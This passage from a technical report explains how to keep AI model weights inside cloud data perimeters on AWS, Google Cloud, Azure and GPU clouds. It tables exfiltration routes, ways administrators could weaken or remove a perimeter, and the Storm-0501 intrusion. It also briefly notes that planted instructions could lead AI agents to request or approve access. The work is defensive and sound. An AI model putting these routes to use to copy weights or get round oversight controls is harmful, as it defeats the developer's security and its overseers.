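AWS's sample code for this kind of sharing lets the other account perform every S3 action on every object in the bucket, so a team that needs one model could also read and overwrite all the others. Even when sharing within the organisation, a developer should grant only read access, and only to that model's files.

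AWS also gives a sample SCP that stops principals from creating or updating a RAM share that is open to accounts outside the organisation. This SCP covers only RAM actions, so the developer should separately restrict who may attach a policy to a model package group. The developer should also look for existing shares, because a new SCP doesn't close them.

### Custom models in Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock is AWS's service for using and customising models without managing servers. A custom model is at first available only in the account and region (a geographical group of data centres) where it was created. To share it, the owner uses AWS Resource Access Manager (RAM), and the recipient then copies it to the region where it will run, according to AWS's *Share a model for another account to use*.

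Unlike SageMaker's groups, Bedrock's custom models can be shared only with accounts in the same organisation. AWS builds this limit into the service, so a model's owner can't relax it and the security team doesn't have to write a policy. This is closer to mandatory control than anything in SageMaker's registry. However, the prerequisites for sharing include inviting the recipient's account to join the organisation if it isn't already a member, so anyone who can add accounts can widen the set of possible recipients.

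If the owner encrypted the model with a key that the owner manages, the recipient also needs permission to use that key. Withdrawing a share later presumably leaves the recipient's copy in place, as with any other copy of the weights.

Weights can also enter Bedrock from an S3 bucket through an import job. An outside account could try to import the developer's weights this way, but according to an answer on AWS re:Post, AWS's support forum, the bucket's owner has to allow that account to read the files and use any custom key that encrypts them. The developer's RCPs on S3 and the key service can block such an import.

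### Azure Machine Learning

In Azure Machine Learning, a team keeps its jobs, models and data in a workspace. Microsoft can attach a managed network to the workspace to control outbound traffic from the machines Microsoft runs for it. An administrator can allow all internet traffic or only traffic to approved destinations, according to Microsoft's *Workspace Managed Virtual Network Isolation*.

In approved-only mode, the machines start with private endpoints to the workspace's own storage account, key vault and container registry. By default, they can also reach several Microsoft services, such as those for sign-in and monitoring, but not other storage accounts. An administrator can add a private endpoint to another storage account only if it is in the same tenant as the workspace. The engineer's storage account B is in a private tenant, so an administrator can't add an endpoint to it. This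 is one of the few places where Azure checks who owns a storage account.

The administrator can also add rules for hostnames or service tags, Microsoft's labels for all the addresses a service uses, but Microsoft then no longer guarantees protection against data loss to those destinations. A team that wants models from Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site, has to add several hostnames, and each of these exceptions needs review.

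Once a workspace is in approved-only mode, nobody can switch it back to open internet access. To move an existing workspace to a managed network, an administrator must first delete its machines and serving endpoints, then recreate them after the change. This avoids the problem with Google's older agents, because no machine keeps the old network access.

#### Microsoft's warning about broad storage rules

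A developer can run the platform's machines on its own virtual network instead. The usual outbound rule that lets them reach Microsoft's managed storage accounts also lets them reach every other storage account in the region. In *Azure Machine Learning data exfiltration prevention*, Microsoft warns that a malicious insider could use this rule to save data to a storage account they created.

Microsoft's remedy is a service endpoint policy that lists the workspace's storage account and an alias, `/services/Azure/MachineLearning`, for the accounts that Microsoft manages. Microsoft's command-line tools can't add the alias, so a team that configures its networks by script has to add it in the web portal.

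Microsoft judges each outbound destination by whether an attacker could write data to it. By its assessment, an attacker could write to Storage and part of Azure Front Door, a service for delivering websites, but not to Microsoft's sign-in service. Microsoft advises replacing the Front Door rule with two specific hostnames. The managed network's list of required rules also includes `AzureFrontDoor`, without specifying which part, so a developer should inspect the rules Azure creates for their workspace.

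#### Registries shared across workspaces

Azure's registries let several workspaces use the same models. But if a workspace's storage account has public access disabled, its users can't share a model to a registry, even a private one. Microsoft's *Network isolation with Azure Machine Learning registries* describes this restriction as a protection against data loss. To permit sharing, an administrator has to allow public access from selected networks and name the registry in the storage account's settings.

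Naming the registry is a narrow exception, but it requires a public access setting other than `SecuredByPerimeter`. A developer could avoid weakening its main weights account by sharing only from a separate account that holds models approved for release to other teams.

A workspace that uses models from a registry needs additional outbound rules. For a workspace on the developer's own network, these again include the broad storage rule, so the service endpoint policy is still necessary. Microsoft recommends private endpoints for registries that customers create and for the storage account and container registry that those registries use.

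### Service agents and their default permissions

A platform needs an identity to read a customer's files. Google creates identities called service agents for this purpose and gives each a predefined role in the project, as Google Cloud's *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制* explains. Custom training code runs as one of these agents unless the customer chooses another identity. According to Google Cloud, the platform's default service agent has access to BigQuery and Cloud Storage.

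A service agent with broad access can let people read data that their own permissions don't cover. Suppose a researcher can start training jobs but isn't allowed to read the weights bucket. If the job's service agent can read the bucket, the researcher's code can read the weights too, because Cloud Storage checks the agent's permissions, not the researcher's. A perimeter doesn't prevent this read, since the job and the bucket are both inside it.

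Google's remedy is a custom service account, which the customer creates and can limit to particular buckets. Different jobs in one project can then have different access. There are two limits to this approach:

- Google allows 20 custom service accounts per project, region and service, so a large research team can't have one for each person.
- Batch inference still uses the platform's service agent to reach storage, even when the customer has configured a custom account.

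The most valuable weights are safer in a project where very few people are allowed to start jobs. Google's serving containers need less attention, because their default account can read the model's files and customers shouldn't expect it to have any other permissions.

On SageMaker, the customer creates the execution role and attaches the policies that set its permissions. AWS offers a ready-made policy for its model registry that lets the role read only S3 objects whose names contain "sagemaker". This gives some protection, but it depends on how people name their files. A policy that lists the exact bucket would be stricter.

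Azure Machine Learning's managed service runs outside the customer's network and reaches storage through a service principal, an identity for programs. According to Microsoft's *Network traffic flow when using a secured workspace*, the customer can admit either its workspace or all the Azure services on a trusted list. Admitting only the workspace is better for a storage account that holds weights.

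Roles for people can also be too broad. Google's administrator role includes `aiplatform.models.export`, the permission to export models. Someone who only sends questions to a model needs a different permission, `aiplatform.endpoints.predict`. In *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, Google Cloud recommends custom roles because the predefined ones often contain more permissions than a person needs.

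### Ways out for a registered model

The table shows how a registered model, or its underlying files, could reach an outside account on each platform. "Possible" means the platform allows the transfer when the identities involved have the necessary permissions and the developer has not set the control in the last column.

| Platform | Action | Possible? | Control that denies it |
|---|---|---|---|
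| Google Agent Platform | Export the model to an outside bucket | Yes, with the export permission | Perimeter that restricts Agent Platform and Cloud Storage |
| Google Agent Platform | Copy the model to an outside project | Yes, if the outside project's service account can read it | The same perimeter |
| SageMaker | Export the weights to an outside bucket | Yes | SCP against writes to outside buckets |
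| SageMaker | Share the model package group with an outside account | Yes, but using the weights also requires access to the bucket and key | SCP against outside RAM shares and limits on group policies; RCPs protect the bucket and key |
| Bedrock | Share a custom model so that an outside account can copy it | No | Limit built into Bedrock |
| Bedrock | Import the original files into an outside account | Yes, if the bucket and key policies allow it | RCPs on S3 and the key service |
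| Azure Machine Learning | Export the weights to an outside storage account | Yes, if outbound rules allow storage in general | Approved-only managed network without added rules, or a service endpoint policy on the developer's own network |
| Azure Machine Learning | Share the model to a registry that the storage account doesn't name | Yes, if the storage account is open to public access | Public access disabled on the storage account |

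## Who can change or remove a perimeter

The permission system that controls access to a model also controls who may edit the perimeter around it. Tamper resistance, the fourth condition, fails if a person or program that can read the weights can also change or suspend the perimeter, or move the weights outside it. Anderson required a reference monitor to be tamperproof for this reason.

### Editing roles and exempt principals

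On Google Cloud, the Access Context Manager Admin and Editor roles can both edit perimeters, according to Google Cloud's *Access control with IAM*. Either role, if granted at the organisation level, covers every access policy, including scoped ones, so anyone who can grant roles at that level can give themselves control of every perimeter. Holding one of these roles doesn't exempt a person from the perimeter, so an administrator who wants to copy the weights to a private bucket outside the perimeter has to edit it first.

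Google Cloud's *Scoped policies* explains that the administrator of a scoped policy can edit its perimeters and let any other user edit them. The administrator can't create another policy or change this one's scope. But the scope limits only which projects the perimeters can protect, and their egress rules can still name projects outside it. A team leader who can read the weights and administers the policy around them could therefore write an egress rule that lets the weights out. The developer can prevent this by putting the weights project in an organisation-level perimeter. A project can belong to only one perimeter across all policies, so no scoped administrator can then add the weights project to their own.

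According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, SCPs don't restrict service-linked roles or the management account, from which the customer runs the organisation. The management account is the greater danger, since an intruder there can ignore the SCPs and edit them. Turning off SCPs as a policy type detaches them all. Turning them back on restores only a default policy that allows everything, and someone has to reattach the rest by hand.

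According to AWS, the management account can also delegate policy management to a member account and specify which actions that account may take, and only the management account can withdraw the delegation. SCPs do bind the delegated account, but they give little protection if that account can edit them, so it shouldn't hold weights either.

Microsoft lists Owner, Contributor and Network Contributor as built-in Azure roles that allow someone to change or delete a network security perimeter. Many teams give Contributor to anyone who builds things in a subscription. A perimeter can cover resources in several subscriptions, so the developer can keep the perimeter itself in a subscription where the weights team has none of these roles.

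According to Microsoft, the perimeter's administrator also sets its mode and can switch a storage account from enforced back to transition mode. The account's own firewall rules can then apply again, unless the account uses the `SecuredByPerimeter` setting, which only someone with permission to change the account can undo.

Azure Policy exemptions are easier to miss because they leave the rule unchanged, so anyone reviewing the rules has to review the exemptions too. In an example from Microsoft, an exemption waives two parts of a policy for every resource in one region. Microsoft says the expiry date is optional, so an exemption meant for a week's work can last for years.

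A global administrator of the tenant can override all of these arrangements. The role gives no direct access to storage accounts or other Azure resources, but Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups* describes a setting that lets global administrators give themselves the right to assign roles in every subscription. They could then give themselves permission to read the weights and edit the perimeter. Azure records the use of this setting in a directory-level log, separate from the standard activity log, so a security team that watches only the standard log won't see it.

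### Moving an account out of the organisation

A person who can't edit the perimeter may still be able to move the whole account that holds the weights. Moving the account copies no files, so a rule that restricts where files can be copied doesn't block the move.

AWS's *CIRT insights*, by the company's incident responders, reports that attackers who gain control of an account have begun removing it from its organisation. The organisation's SCPs and central logging then no longer cover the account. AWS recommends an SCP that denies `organizations:LeaveOrganization`. AWS says that organisations created in its web console after 10 July 2026 automatically get an SCP that does this and also prevents member accounts from being closed. Older organisations have to add it themselves.

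Since November 2025, accounts have also been able to transfer directly from one organisation to another by accepting an invitation from the new organisation (AWS, 2025). AWS says that policies and logging apply throughout the transfer, but afterwards the account is subject to the policies of the new organisation, which might belong to the intruder. It would be sensible to also deny `organizations:AcceptHandshake`, the action that accepts an invitation. AWS's managed policies include an SCP that does this, and customers can't change it, so it resists tampering better than one they write themselves.

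The management account can still remove any member account. For accounts that have a legitimate reason to leave on their own, AWS suggests a separate organisational unit without the ban on leaving. Anyone who can move accounts into that unit can exempt them from the ban, and a developer that never needs to release accounts this way can omit the unit.

By default, nobody can migrate a Google Cloud project to another organisation while a perimeter protects it, according to Google Cloud's *Handle special cases*. An earlier version of the page warned that the block might not work for up to a day after someone created or updated the perimeter. Google Cloud says that even without a perimeter, the migration fails unless the organisation's policy lists the destination, and that the person making the move needs the Organization Policy Admin role in both organisations.

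After an administrator removes a project from its perimeter, up to a day may pass before anyone can migrate it. That delay does little to keep weights secret, because the project is already outside the perimeter and someone can copy the files without migrating the project.

Azure's default is the most permissive. According to Microsoft's *Manage Azure subscription policies*, subscription owners, including those who are only guests in the company's tenant, can transfer a subscription to any other tenant they belong to. An engineer who owns the subscription that holds the weights could therefore move it to a private tenant. A global administrator can prevent this by setting the policy on subscriptions leaving the tenant to "Permit no one". Only global administrators can see the list of users exempt from the policy, so an auditor needs their help to check it.

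### The Storm-0501 attack

Microsoft's *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (August 2025) describes how a criminal group, Storm-0501, gained top-level control of the cloud of an unnamed large enterprise with several subsidiaries. The attackers first tried to sign in as several privileged users but failed because the company required a second proof of identity. They then took over a global administrator identity that had no second proof registered.

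The attackers then gave themselves the Owner role on all the Azure subscriptions they could reach. They opened storage accounts that had been closed to the internet, copied the data out and began deleting the originals to pressure the victim. Microsoft's report doesn't mention a network security perimeter, but an Owner could have edited or deleted one.

Resource locks and immutability policies slowed the deletion by making some of the attackers' requests fail. Resource locks block changes to a resource, and immutability policies stop anyone from altering or deleting stored files for a set period. The attackers then removed several of these protections, but some of the immutability policies stayed in place. The attackers encrypted the remaining files and deleted the key. Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default.

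These protections all preserve data, but none prevents someone from reading it. A developer whose weights are copied in this way still has the originals but cannot recover their secrecy as it could recover a deleted key. Microsoft has since reduced the permissions of a directory-synchronisation role that the attackers abused. The more general defence is to ensure that no single stolen identity is enough to change or remove the perimeter.

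### Limiting what one administrator can do

The first step is to ensure that no one who can read the weights can also change the perimeter. The developer lists the people and programs with each kind of access and removes any overlap. A deployment program that can edit the perimeter and read the bucket is as dangerous as an employee who can do both. Indirect access also counts, because someone who can add members to the administrators' group can add themselves.

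The developer should then make the editing role temporary. Google's Privileged Access Manager grants a role for a limited time on request. Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* applies it to the removal of a lien, a marker that prevents a project from being deleted. The requester must give a reason, a named approver must agree, and in the example the role lasts at most one hour. A developer could use the same settings for the role that edits perimeters, as long as nobody also holds that role permanently. An hour is still enough to copy several terabytes, so the approval matters more than the time limit.

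Azure administrators can hold temporary roles through a tool called Privileged Identity Management. When a global administrator's temporary role ends, the setting that gives them access to every subscription stays on. Microsoft advises administrators to turn it off before they deactivate the role, but they may forget or choose not to.

#### Approval by several people

Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* says customers can require two levels of approval, one after the other, with up to five approvals at each. Google Cloud's *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager* says an approver who belongs to both levels can approve only once, and a single denial ends the request. The second level is a preview feature for customers with a higher tier of Google's Security Command Center.

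Google also allows service accounts and AI agents to act as approvers. For a weights perimeter, at least one approver should be a person, because planted instructions that mislead one agent into requesting access might mislead another into approving it. Google's approvers agree only to give someone the role, so an administrator who receives it can make a different change from the one they described.

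AWS's multi-party approval avoids that problem because the approvers vote on a particular operation. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* sets out the process:

1. A requester tries to carry out a protected operation, and AWS holds it.
2. Members of an approval team receive an email, read the details in a separate portal and vote.
3. If enough of them approve within 24 hours, say three out of five, AWS carries out the operation with the requester's permissions. It counts silence as a rejection.

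Once a team is active, changing its members or the number of votes it needs also requires the team's approval, so an administrator alone can't replace the approvers. Until February 2026, someone who managed the company's logins could have reset an approver's credentials and voted in their place. AWS now prevents this by emailing a one-time code to the approver's registered address for each vote (AWS, 2026). *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (AWS, 2026) recommends a test vote every 90 days to find approvers who no longer respond.

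Multi-party approval would suit perimeter changes well, but AWS didn't offer it for them. In May 2026, AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* listed protected operations in only two services, AWS Backup and AWS Payment Cryptography. An administrator with the right permissions could still edit an SCP alone.

#### Reviewed code and emergency access

Customers can build a similar check themselves by keeping the perimeter's rules as text files in a code repository. An administrator proposes a change, a second person reviews the exact wording, and a deployment program applies it. Google Cloud recommends human or automated review for code that creates storage buckets. The review is binding only if the deployment program is the only identity that can edit the perimeter. Otherwise, an administrator can skip the review and make the change directly. Anyone who controls the repository or the program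 also controls the perimeter, so they shouldn't have access to the weights either.

The usual process for changing a perimeter can fail. A faulty rule might lock out the deployment program, for example, so the developer needs an emergency identity that can bypass the process. Two people should each hold part of what is needed to use it, and every use should set off an alert. AWS says that multi-party approval may be a poor choice for operations that can't wait. For a weights perimeter, the urgent changes are mostly those that tighten the rules during an attack, so one person should be able to make them quickly. Waiting to loosen the rules usually delays only someone's work, so that can require a second person.

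#### Logs the administrator cannot alter

An administrator who can edit the perimeter and then delete the record of the edit may escape notice. Although logs don't stop a theft, the developer should send them to a separate account that perimeter administrators can't manage, under a retention rule that prevents early deletion. Google's Bucket Lock and Azure's immutability policies can enforce this rule for stored files. Some of the Azure policies failed in the Storm-0501 case, so the choice of settings matters.

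The providers enforce only part of each remedy:

| Remedy | What the provider enforces | What depends on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate administration from access | Refuses edits by anyone without the role | Making sure nobody has, or can acquire, both kinds of access |
| Temporary elevation | Ends the role on time | Removing permanent grants and, on Azure, turning off access to all subscriptions |
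| Approval by several people | On Google, holds back the role until enough people approve | On AWS, the whole procedure for policy changes |
| Reviewed code | Limits editing to the deployment program, if the customer sets this up | The review, and control of the repository |
| Emergency access | Checks the emergency identity's credentials | Who holds them and when they may use them |
| Protected logs | Refuses deletion during a locked retention period | Where the logs go and who reads them |

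### Whether a security officer is a weakness

Traditional mandatory access control systems, including Multics, also let someone, usually a security officer, change the labels. Someone has to correct mistakes and admit new suppliers, so it would be unreasonable to fail a cloud perimeter merely because an administrator can edit it.

But the officer does not need to be able to read the data. The fourth condition applies to the people and programs that the perimeter confines, and on any of the three clouds a developer can keep all of them out of the roles that can edit the perimeter. A well-run perimeter can therefore meet the condition against an ordinary researcher, a hijacked training job or an AI agent.

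The separation is harder to maintain for a cloud's most senior administrators. They can usually grant roles, so an officer at that level who can't read the weights may be able to give themselves access. Azure documents this power as a way to recover lost subscriptions. If using the top-level role requires a second person's approval, two people have to collude to abuse it. This is roughly the level of protection that the older military systems offered, since an officer and a reader working together could defeat those too. Without the second approval, the perimeter depends on one administrator being honest and their login being secure.

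### The provider's own staff

Some of the provider's employees can also reach customers' data, for example to answer a support request. Google's Access Approval lets the customer accept or refuse each request for access, and the request identifies the Google employee who made it. To use Access Approval, according to Cloudaware's *Google Access Approval is not enabled*, the customer must also turn on Access Transparency, which logs access by Google's staff, and pay for one of the two higher levels of support. Azure has a similar feature called Customer Lockbox.

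A developer with valuable weights has good reason to use these controls and to make sure that whoever approves a request understands what the employee will be able to see. However, the provider's software enforces the approval and writes the log, so the customer still has to trust the engineers who maintain it. Lampson made the same point about the supervisor, and no perimeter setting removes the need for that trust. Confidential computing can reduce what those engineers can read while a model is running.

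## Weights that move between several cloud providers

A developer that runs one model on several clouds has to trust every provider's engineers and build a separate perimeter in each cloud. Each perimeter covers only its own cloud, so when a program sends weights from AWS to Google Cloud, the AWS rules stop applying and whatever rules the developer has written for Google Cloud apply instead. This makes the second condition, protection that follows the data, much harder to meet than it is within one cloud.

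### Developers that use several clouds

In March 2026, OpenAI listed Microsoft, Oracle, AWS, CoreWeave and Google Cloud as its cloud suppliers (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says AWS runs some of its core AI workloads under a $38 billion agreement. Microsoft remains its primary cloud partner, but an amended agreement lets OpenAI serve all its products through any provider. In December, AWS announced that it would offer OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber on Bedrock, according to クラウド Watch's *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表* (2026). OpenAI also uses specialised GPU clouds, companies that mainly rent out AI chips. One of them, TensorWave, will supply it with 457 megawatts of capacity over six years, according to Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026).

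Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and sells access to the models through AWS, Google Cloud and Azure (Anthropic, 2026). Its October 2026 prospectus also lists computing capacity from SpaceX and describes software that assigns work to different chips across the providers, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reported that a draft of the prospectus also listed two specialised clouds, Nscale and Lambda.

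Neither company has said which weights are on which cloud. But a cloud can't run a model without a copy of its weights, so each cloud that serves a model is another place where the weights need protection. When a provider sells the model through its own platform, the copy may be in an account that the provider controls, where the developer's policies don't apply.

When four clouds hold the same weights, a serious mistake in any one cloud's perimeter is enough to expose them. If each cloud had a 2% chance of such a mistake per year, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%.

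### Twelve exceptions or three

Suppose the developer uses AWS, Google Cloud, Azure and a specialised GPU cloud. If weights may move from any cloud to any other, each of the four needs exceptions for three destinations, or 12 in total. If the developer trains only in AWS and the other clouds only receive finished models, three exceptions are enough. A fifth cloud would raise these totals to 20 and four.

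The direction of the exceptions matters more than their number, although fewer are easier to review. If all four clouds can exchange weights freely, they in effect share one label, and an intruder who controls the right program in any of them can move weights to the cloud with the weakest rules. If the weights all come from a single source, the receiving clouds can refuse every outgoing transfer of weights. An intruder in the GPU cloud could then reach only the models already there, and could not use these exceptions to fetch unreleased models from AWS or replace the originals with altered ones. The copy in the GPU cloud would still be protected only by that cloud's own security.

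A developer that trains in two clouds can't publish weights from a single source. If AWS and Google Cloud exchange weights in both directions and AWS supplies the other two providers, the developer needs four perimeter exceptions. Fine-tuning a model in Azure and sending it back would require a fifth, so it may be better to do all fine-tuning where the original model was trained.

Each exception should name an identity, a method and a destination. For example, it could let one publishing program create objects in one bucket in the developer's Google project. If the exception doesn't name an identity, a hostile library elsewhere on the training network could use it too. Limiting the method to creating objects prevents the program from reading the models already in the bucket. If the exception doesn't name a destination, the program can write the weights to a stranger's bucket in the same cloud.

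### What a rule can name in another cloud

None of the three large providers has a general rule that can contain all of this when the destination is in another cloud:

| Provider | What a rule can specify | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | An S3 bucket or Azure storage container, for BigQuery Omni only | A training machine's uploads to that bucket |
| AWS | The outside services that may receive a program's identity token | The bucket the program then writes to |
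| Azure | A hostname, in a network security perimeter's outbound rules | Uploads from training machines, which can't join the perimeter |

An egress rule for a Google Cloud perimeter can list `externalResources`, with entries such as `s3://BUCKET_NAME`, but Google Cloud uses this field only for BigQuery Omni, which runs queries on data stored in other clouds. When a training machine uploads weights to S3, the perimeter doesn't check the request, because it goes to an ordinary internet address.

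The developer can have the receiving cloud check the destination instead. The developer connects the two clouds privately, so that requests from AWS to Cloud Storage arrive through one of its own networks inside its Google perimeter. Google should then treat the sending machine as a client inside the perimeter and refuse a write to a bucket outside it. Requests from Google to S3 can go through an S3 endpoint in the developer's AWS network, and the endpoint's policy checks who owns the bucket. For Azure, a private endpoint connects to a single storage account. These methods work only if the sending machines have no other route to the receiving cloud.

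The arrangement also extends the Google perimeter to machines in AWS. An intruder on one of those machines who had valid permissions could read protected data in Google Cloud, so the developer should open the connection only to the publishing machines.

### Identities without stored keys

A program in AWS has to prove its identity to Google Cloud before it can write there. The older method is to give it a long-lived key, a kind of password stored in a file. A thief who copies the file can use the key until someone cancels it. Federated identity avoids this by letting one cloud accept another's word for who is calling:

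1. The publishing program asks AWS for a token. AWS checks that the program may request one and that the token is for an approved outside service.
2. AWS issues a short-lived, signed statement of the program's identity.
3. Google Cloud verifies the signature and looks for the identity in a workload identity pool, a group of outside identities that the developer has agreed to accept.
4. Cloud Storage checks the identity's permissions. If the request comes from outside the perimeter, an ingress rule must allow it too.

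AWS's *Controlling access with IAM policies* explains that the condition key `sts:IdentityTokenAudience` limits which outside services can receive tokens. According to Google Cloud, its perimeter rules can name outside identities with a particular attribute or, with an asterisk, every identity in a pool. The asterisk would also admit any program added to the pool later.

For transfers in the other direction, AWS has to recognise a program in Google Cloud. According to Classmethod, AWS customers have been able since January 2026 to check details specific to Google's and Oracle's tokens, both in a role's policy and in resource control policies. These checks matter because many customers share the same outside identity service. Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* warns that if a role's policy lacks the necessary conditions, anyone who opens an account with the outside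 service may be able to use the role. Wiz found more than twenty vendors that offer this kind of connection to AWS.

Federated identity restricts only the developer's own identities. A malicious library that contains its author's Google Cloud login doesn't need an AWS token, so the developer still has to rely on the check at the destination.

### Private links and transfer services

Private links between clouds used to take weeks or months to arrange. AWS now offers one that customers can set up in minutes and that keeps traffic off the public internet (AWS, 2026). It was generally available for Google Cloud and Oracle and in preview for Azure by the end of August, according to AWS (2026). Google has sold a similar service since 2023 that also connects to Alibaba Cloud, according to InfoQ (2026).

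A link of this kind protects weights from interception on the internet, but it doesn't control which files cross it. Its routes work in both directions by default, so a developer that only wants to publish from AWS has to block connections opened from the other side. AWS offers an optional firewall for inspecting the traffic. The link's built-in encryption covers only traffic between the two providers' routers, and each provider handles encryption on its own network.

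The free version of the AWS link runs at 500 megabits per second, according to AWS (2026), enough to send a 1 TB model in about four and a half hours. A security team that needs a day to detect and stop a copy would need the link to be less than a fifth as fast. A link at 10 gigabits per second costs roughly $9,000 a month with no limit on volume, according to webhosting.today (2026), so an unauthorised copy would not increase the bill. The developer should add its own volume limit and raise it only for planned transfers.

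A managed transfer service copies files between clouds from the provider's own servers. The developer doesn't have to run a publishing machine, but the traffic bypasses the developer's firewall and private link. The developer has to control who can create or edit a transfer job, because the job's settings determine the destination. For weights, a publishing program on the developer's own network is easier to confine.

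### Oracle, GPU clouds and leased data centres

Oracle's access policies provide part of a data perimeter. An identity in one tenancy, Oracle's top-level container, can use a resource in another only if the caller's administrators "endorse" the access and the owner's administrators "admit" it. An engineer using a work identity therefore can't copy weights to a personal tenancy unless the employer has endorsed it, whereas on AWS the employer has to write a service control policy to prevent the copy. Oracle's rule doesn't stop a malicious library that uses its author's identity to write to the author's bucket, because the identity and the bucket are in the same tenancy.

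Specialised GPU clouds need a closer look because they mainly sell machines, not the services around them. Before sending weights to one, a developer should find out whether the provider's storage service can refuse writes to another customer's bucket regardless of the credentials used, and whether outbound traffic can be blocked at a point that software on the rented machines can't change. If the provider can't demonstrate the storage control, the developer has to depend on blocking outbound traffic, and should prudently keep unreleased models elsewhere.

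Forlini reports that Anthropic is also setting up its own data centres, where partners will manage the buildings and lease it the computing capacity. If a developer runs its own storage there, no other customer shares the storage service's address, so an ordinary firewall can block its machines from reaching other organisations' buckets. But the developer has to build and test everything else itself, including the access checks a cloud provider would supply.

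### Encrypted weights that travel with their protection

The main alternative is attested release, in which the developer encrypts the weights before uploading them and gives the key only to machines running approved software. Ordinary storage encryption doesn't give this protection to a copy in another cloud, because the original key doesn't apply to the copy.

A file that the developer has encrypted itself stays unreadable without the key, whether it is in one of the four clouds, a forgotten backup or the engineer's private bucket B. The same key policy applies to every copy, however many perimeter exceptions the developer has made between the clouds. If the developer stops using a cloud, it can refuse to release the key there. Old copies in that cloud then become useless even if nobody deletes them, although machines that have already loaded the model are unaffected until they restart.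 A perimeter can't disable a copy that has already left it.

Machines in all four clouds then need to reach the key service, which again requires a few exceptions. If the key is inside a Google perimeter, a machine outside needs an ingress rule to use it. Creating an encrypted disk outside the perimeter with that key also requires an egress rule, according to Google Cloud.

Proving which software a machine runs can also require an exception. Google's Confidential Space, which runs approved software in encrypted memory, has to download certificates from two projects that Google owns. The rule Google Cloud provides for this names both projects and allows only the method that reads objects, but it lets any identity use that method. That is acceptable here because data can only come in, but an exception for publishing weights should restrict which identities can use it.

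Attested release also works only on machines whose chips support it, which limits developers that use several kinds of chips. Anthropic's software, for example, spreads work over four families of chips. If one cloud's machines lack that support, a developer has to give them the key based on an ordinary login, which makes the weights easier to steal there than on machines that have it.

All this protection ends once an approved machine decrypts and loads the weights. A program on that machine can then write them to a new, unencrypted file.

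### Fine-tuned and compressed copies

When a job in the GPU cloud decrypts the weights, fine-tunes the model and saves the result, the new file has no protection of its own until some program encrypts it, even though Denning's rule would give it the original's label. The same is true of a copy compressed from eight bits per number to four.

| Action | Perimeter around the job | Weights encrypted under the developer's key |
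|---|---|---|
| Copy the encrypted original to an outside account | Refused if the perimeter checks the request | Copy is unreadable |
| Save a fine-tuned copy inside the perimeter | Allowed; the perimeter protects it there | Readable unless the job encrypts it |
| Send a compressed copy to another cloud under an exception | Allowed; only the other cloud's rules then apply | Readable unless the job encrypts it |

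Perimeters handle new files better than encryption does, as long as the files aren't moved. For example, Google Cloud says its perimeter covers both the tuning of open models and the model registry on Agent Platform, so a fine-tuned copy is inside the perimeter from the start.

The developer can get the same result across clouds by having the approved software encrypt every large file before saving it, under a key with the same release policy as the key for the original weights. Derived copies would then have the same protection. This suits a fixed job, such as converting finished weights to a smaller format for serving, because the code seldom changes and the developer can review it thoroughly.

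Weights are harder to protect during research because a researcher's own code works on the decrypted weights in memory and can skip the encryption step. The developer therefore has to block every way for the machine to send or save files except the one that encrypts them. This again requires rules about where data can go, in whichever cloud the job runs.

Some outputs, such as test scores and error logs, have to stay readable, so the software could leave files below a certain size unencrypted. But some fine-tuning methods save only the changes to a model, often in a file less than a hundredth of the model's size, which might fall under the limit. The file is useless without the original weights, but a thief who had already stolen those could use it to update the stolen copy, so the developer should encrypt these files as well.

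## Checking that a perimeter holds: policy proofs, trial runs and logs

A developer that has written all these rules still needs grounds to believe that they work. Checkability, the fifth condition, covers three separate claims:

1. The written policies mean what the security team intended.
2. The provider's software enforces them.
3. No path that the weights could take avoids them.

One claim can fail while the others hold. For example, the Bedrock fault left correctly written policies partly unenforced, and a Google perimeter with no faults still doesn't check file traffic to NetApp Volumes. Mathematical proof can largely settle what a policy means, but evidence about enforcement and about paths the perimeter doesn't cover comes from tests, logs and the provider's statements.

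### Policies as logical formulas

AWS policies are hard to check by eye because their statements interact. Some customers search for risky patterns, such as a wildcard in place of a named principal, but a pattern search takes no account of what the other statements allow or deny. In 2018, Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, described Zelkova, an AWS tool that translates a policy into a formula. The formula is true for exactly the requests that the policy allows:

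(A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D₁ ∨ D₂ ∨ …)

Here ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Each A describes the requests that one allow statement matches, and each D describes those that one deny statement matches. Zelkova passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

One of the paper's examples is a university policy that lets everyone read a course's files but denies students the exam answers. Anyone else on the internet can read the answers, because the deny rule applies only to students. A reviewer might still approve the policy because it blocks the students.

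### A query about outside buckets

Suppose the security team wants to know whether a work identity can write to any bucket outside the organisation. The identity's ordinary policy lets it read and write objects in any bucket. The service control policy (SCP) shown earlier denies writes unless the target belongs to the developer's organisation, and no other policy denies anything. The owner of an outside bucket controls that bucket's policy, so the team has to assume in its query that the bucket's policy allows everything.

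Let a be the action and o the identifier of the organisation that owns the target. Let e mean that the request includes such an identifier.

| Part of the query | Formula |
|---|---|
| Ordinary permission | P = (a = read) ∨ (a = write) |
| The SCP's deny | D = (a = write) ∧ (e → o ≠ ours) |
| A write to an outside target | Q = (a = write) ∧ ¬(e ∧ o = ours) |

The arrow means "if … then", and the expression is true when e is false. This matches the SCP, which also denies the write when the identifier is missing.

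The solver looks for a request that satisfies P ∧ ¬D ∧ Q. Q requires a write. For a write, ¬D holds only if the identifier is present and equals the developer's, which Q rules out. ¬D and Q therefore contradict each other, so no such request exists.

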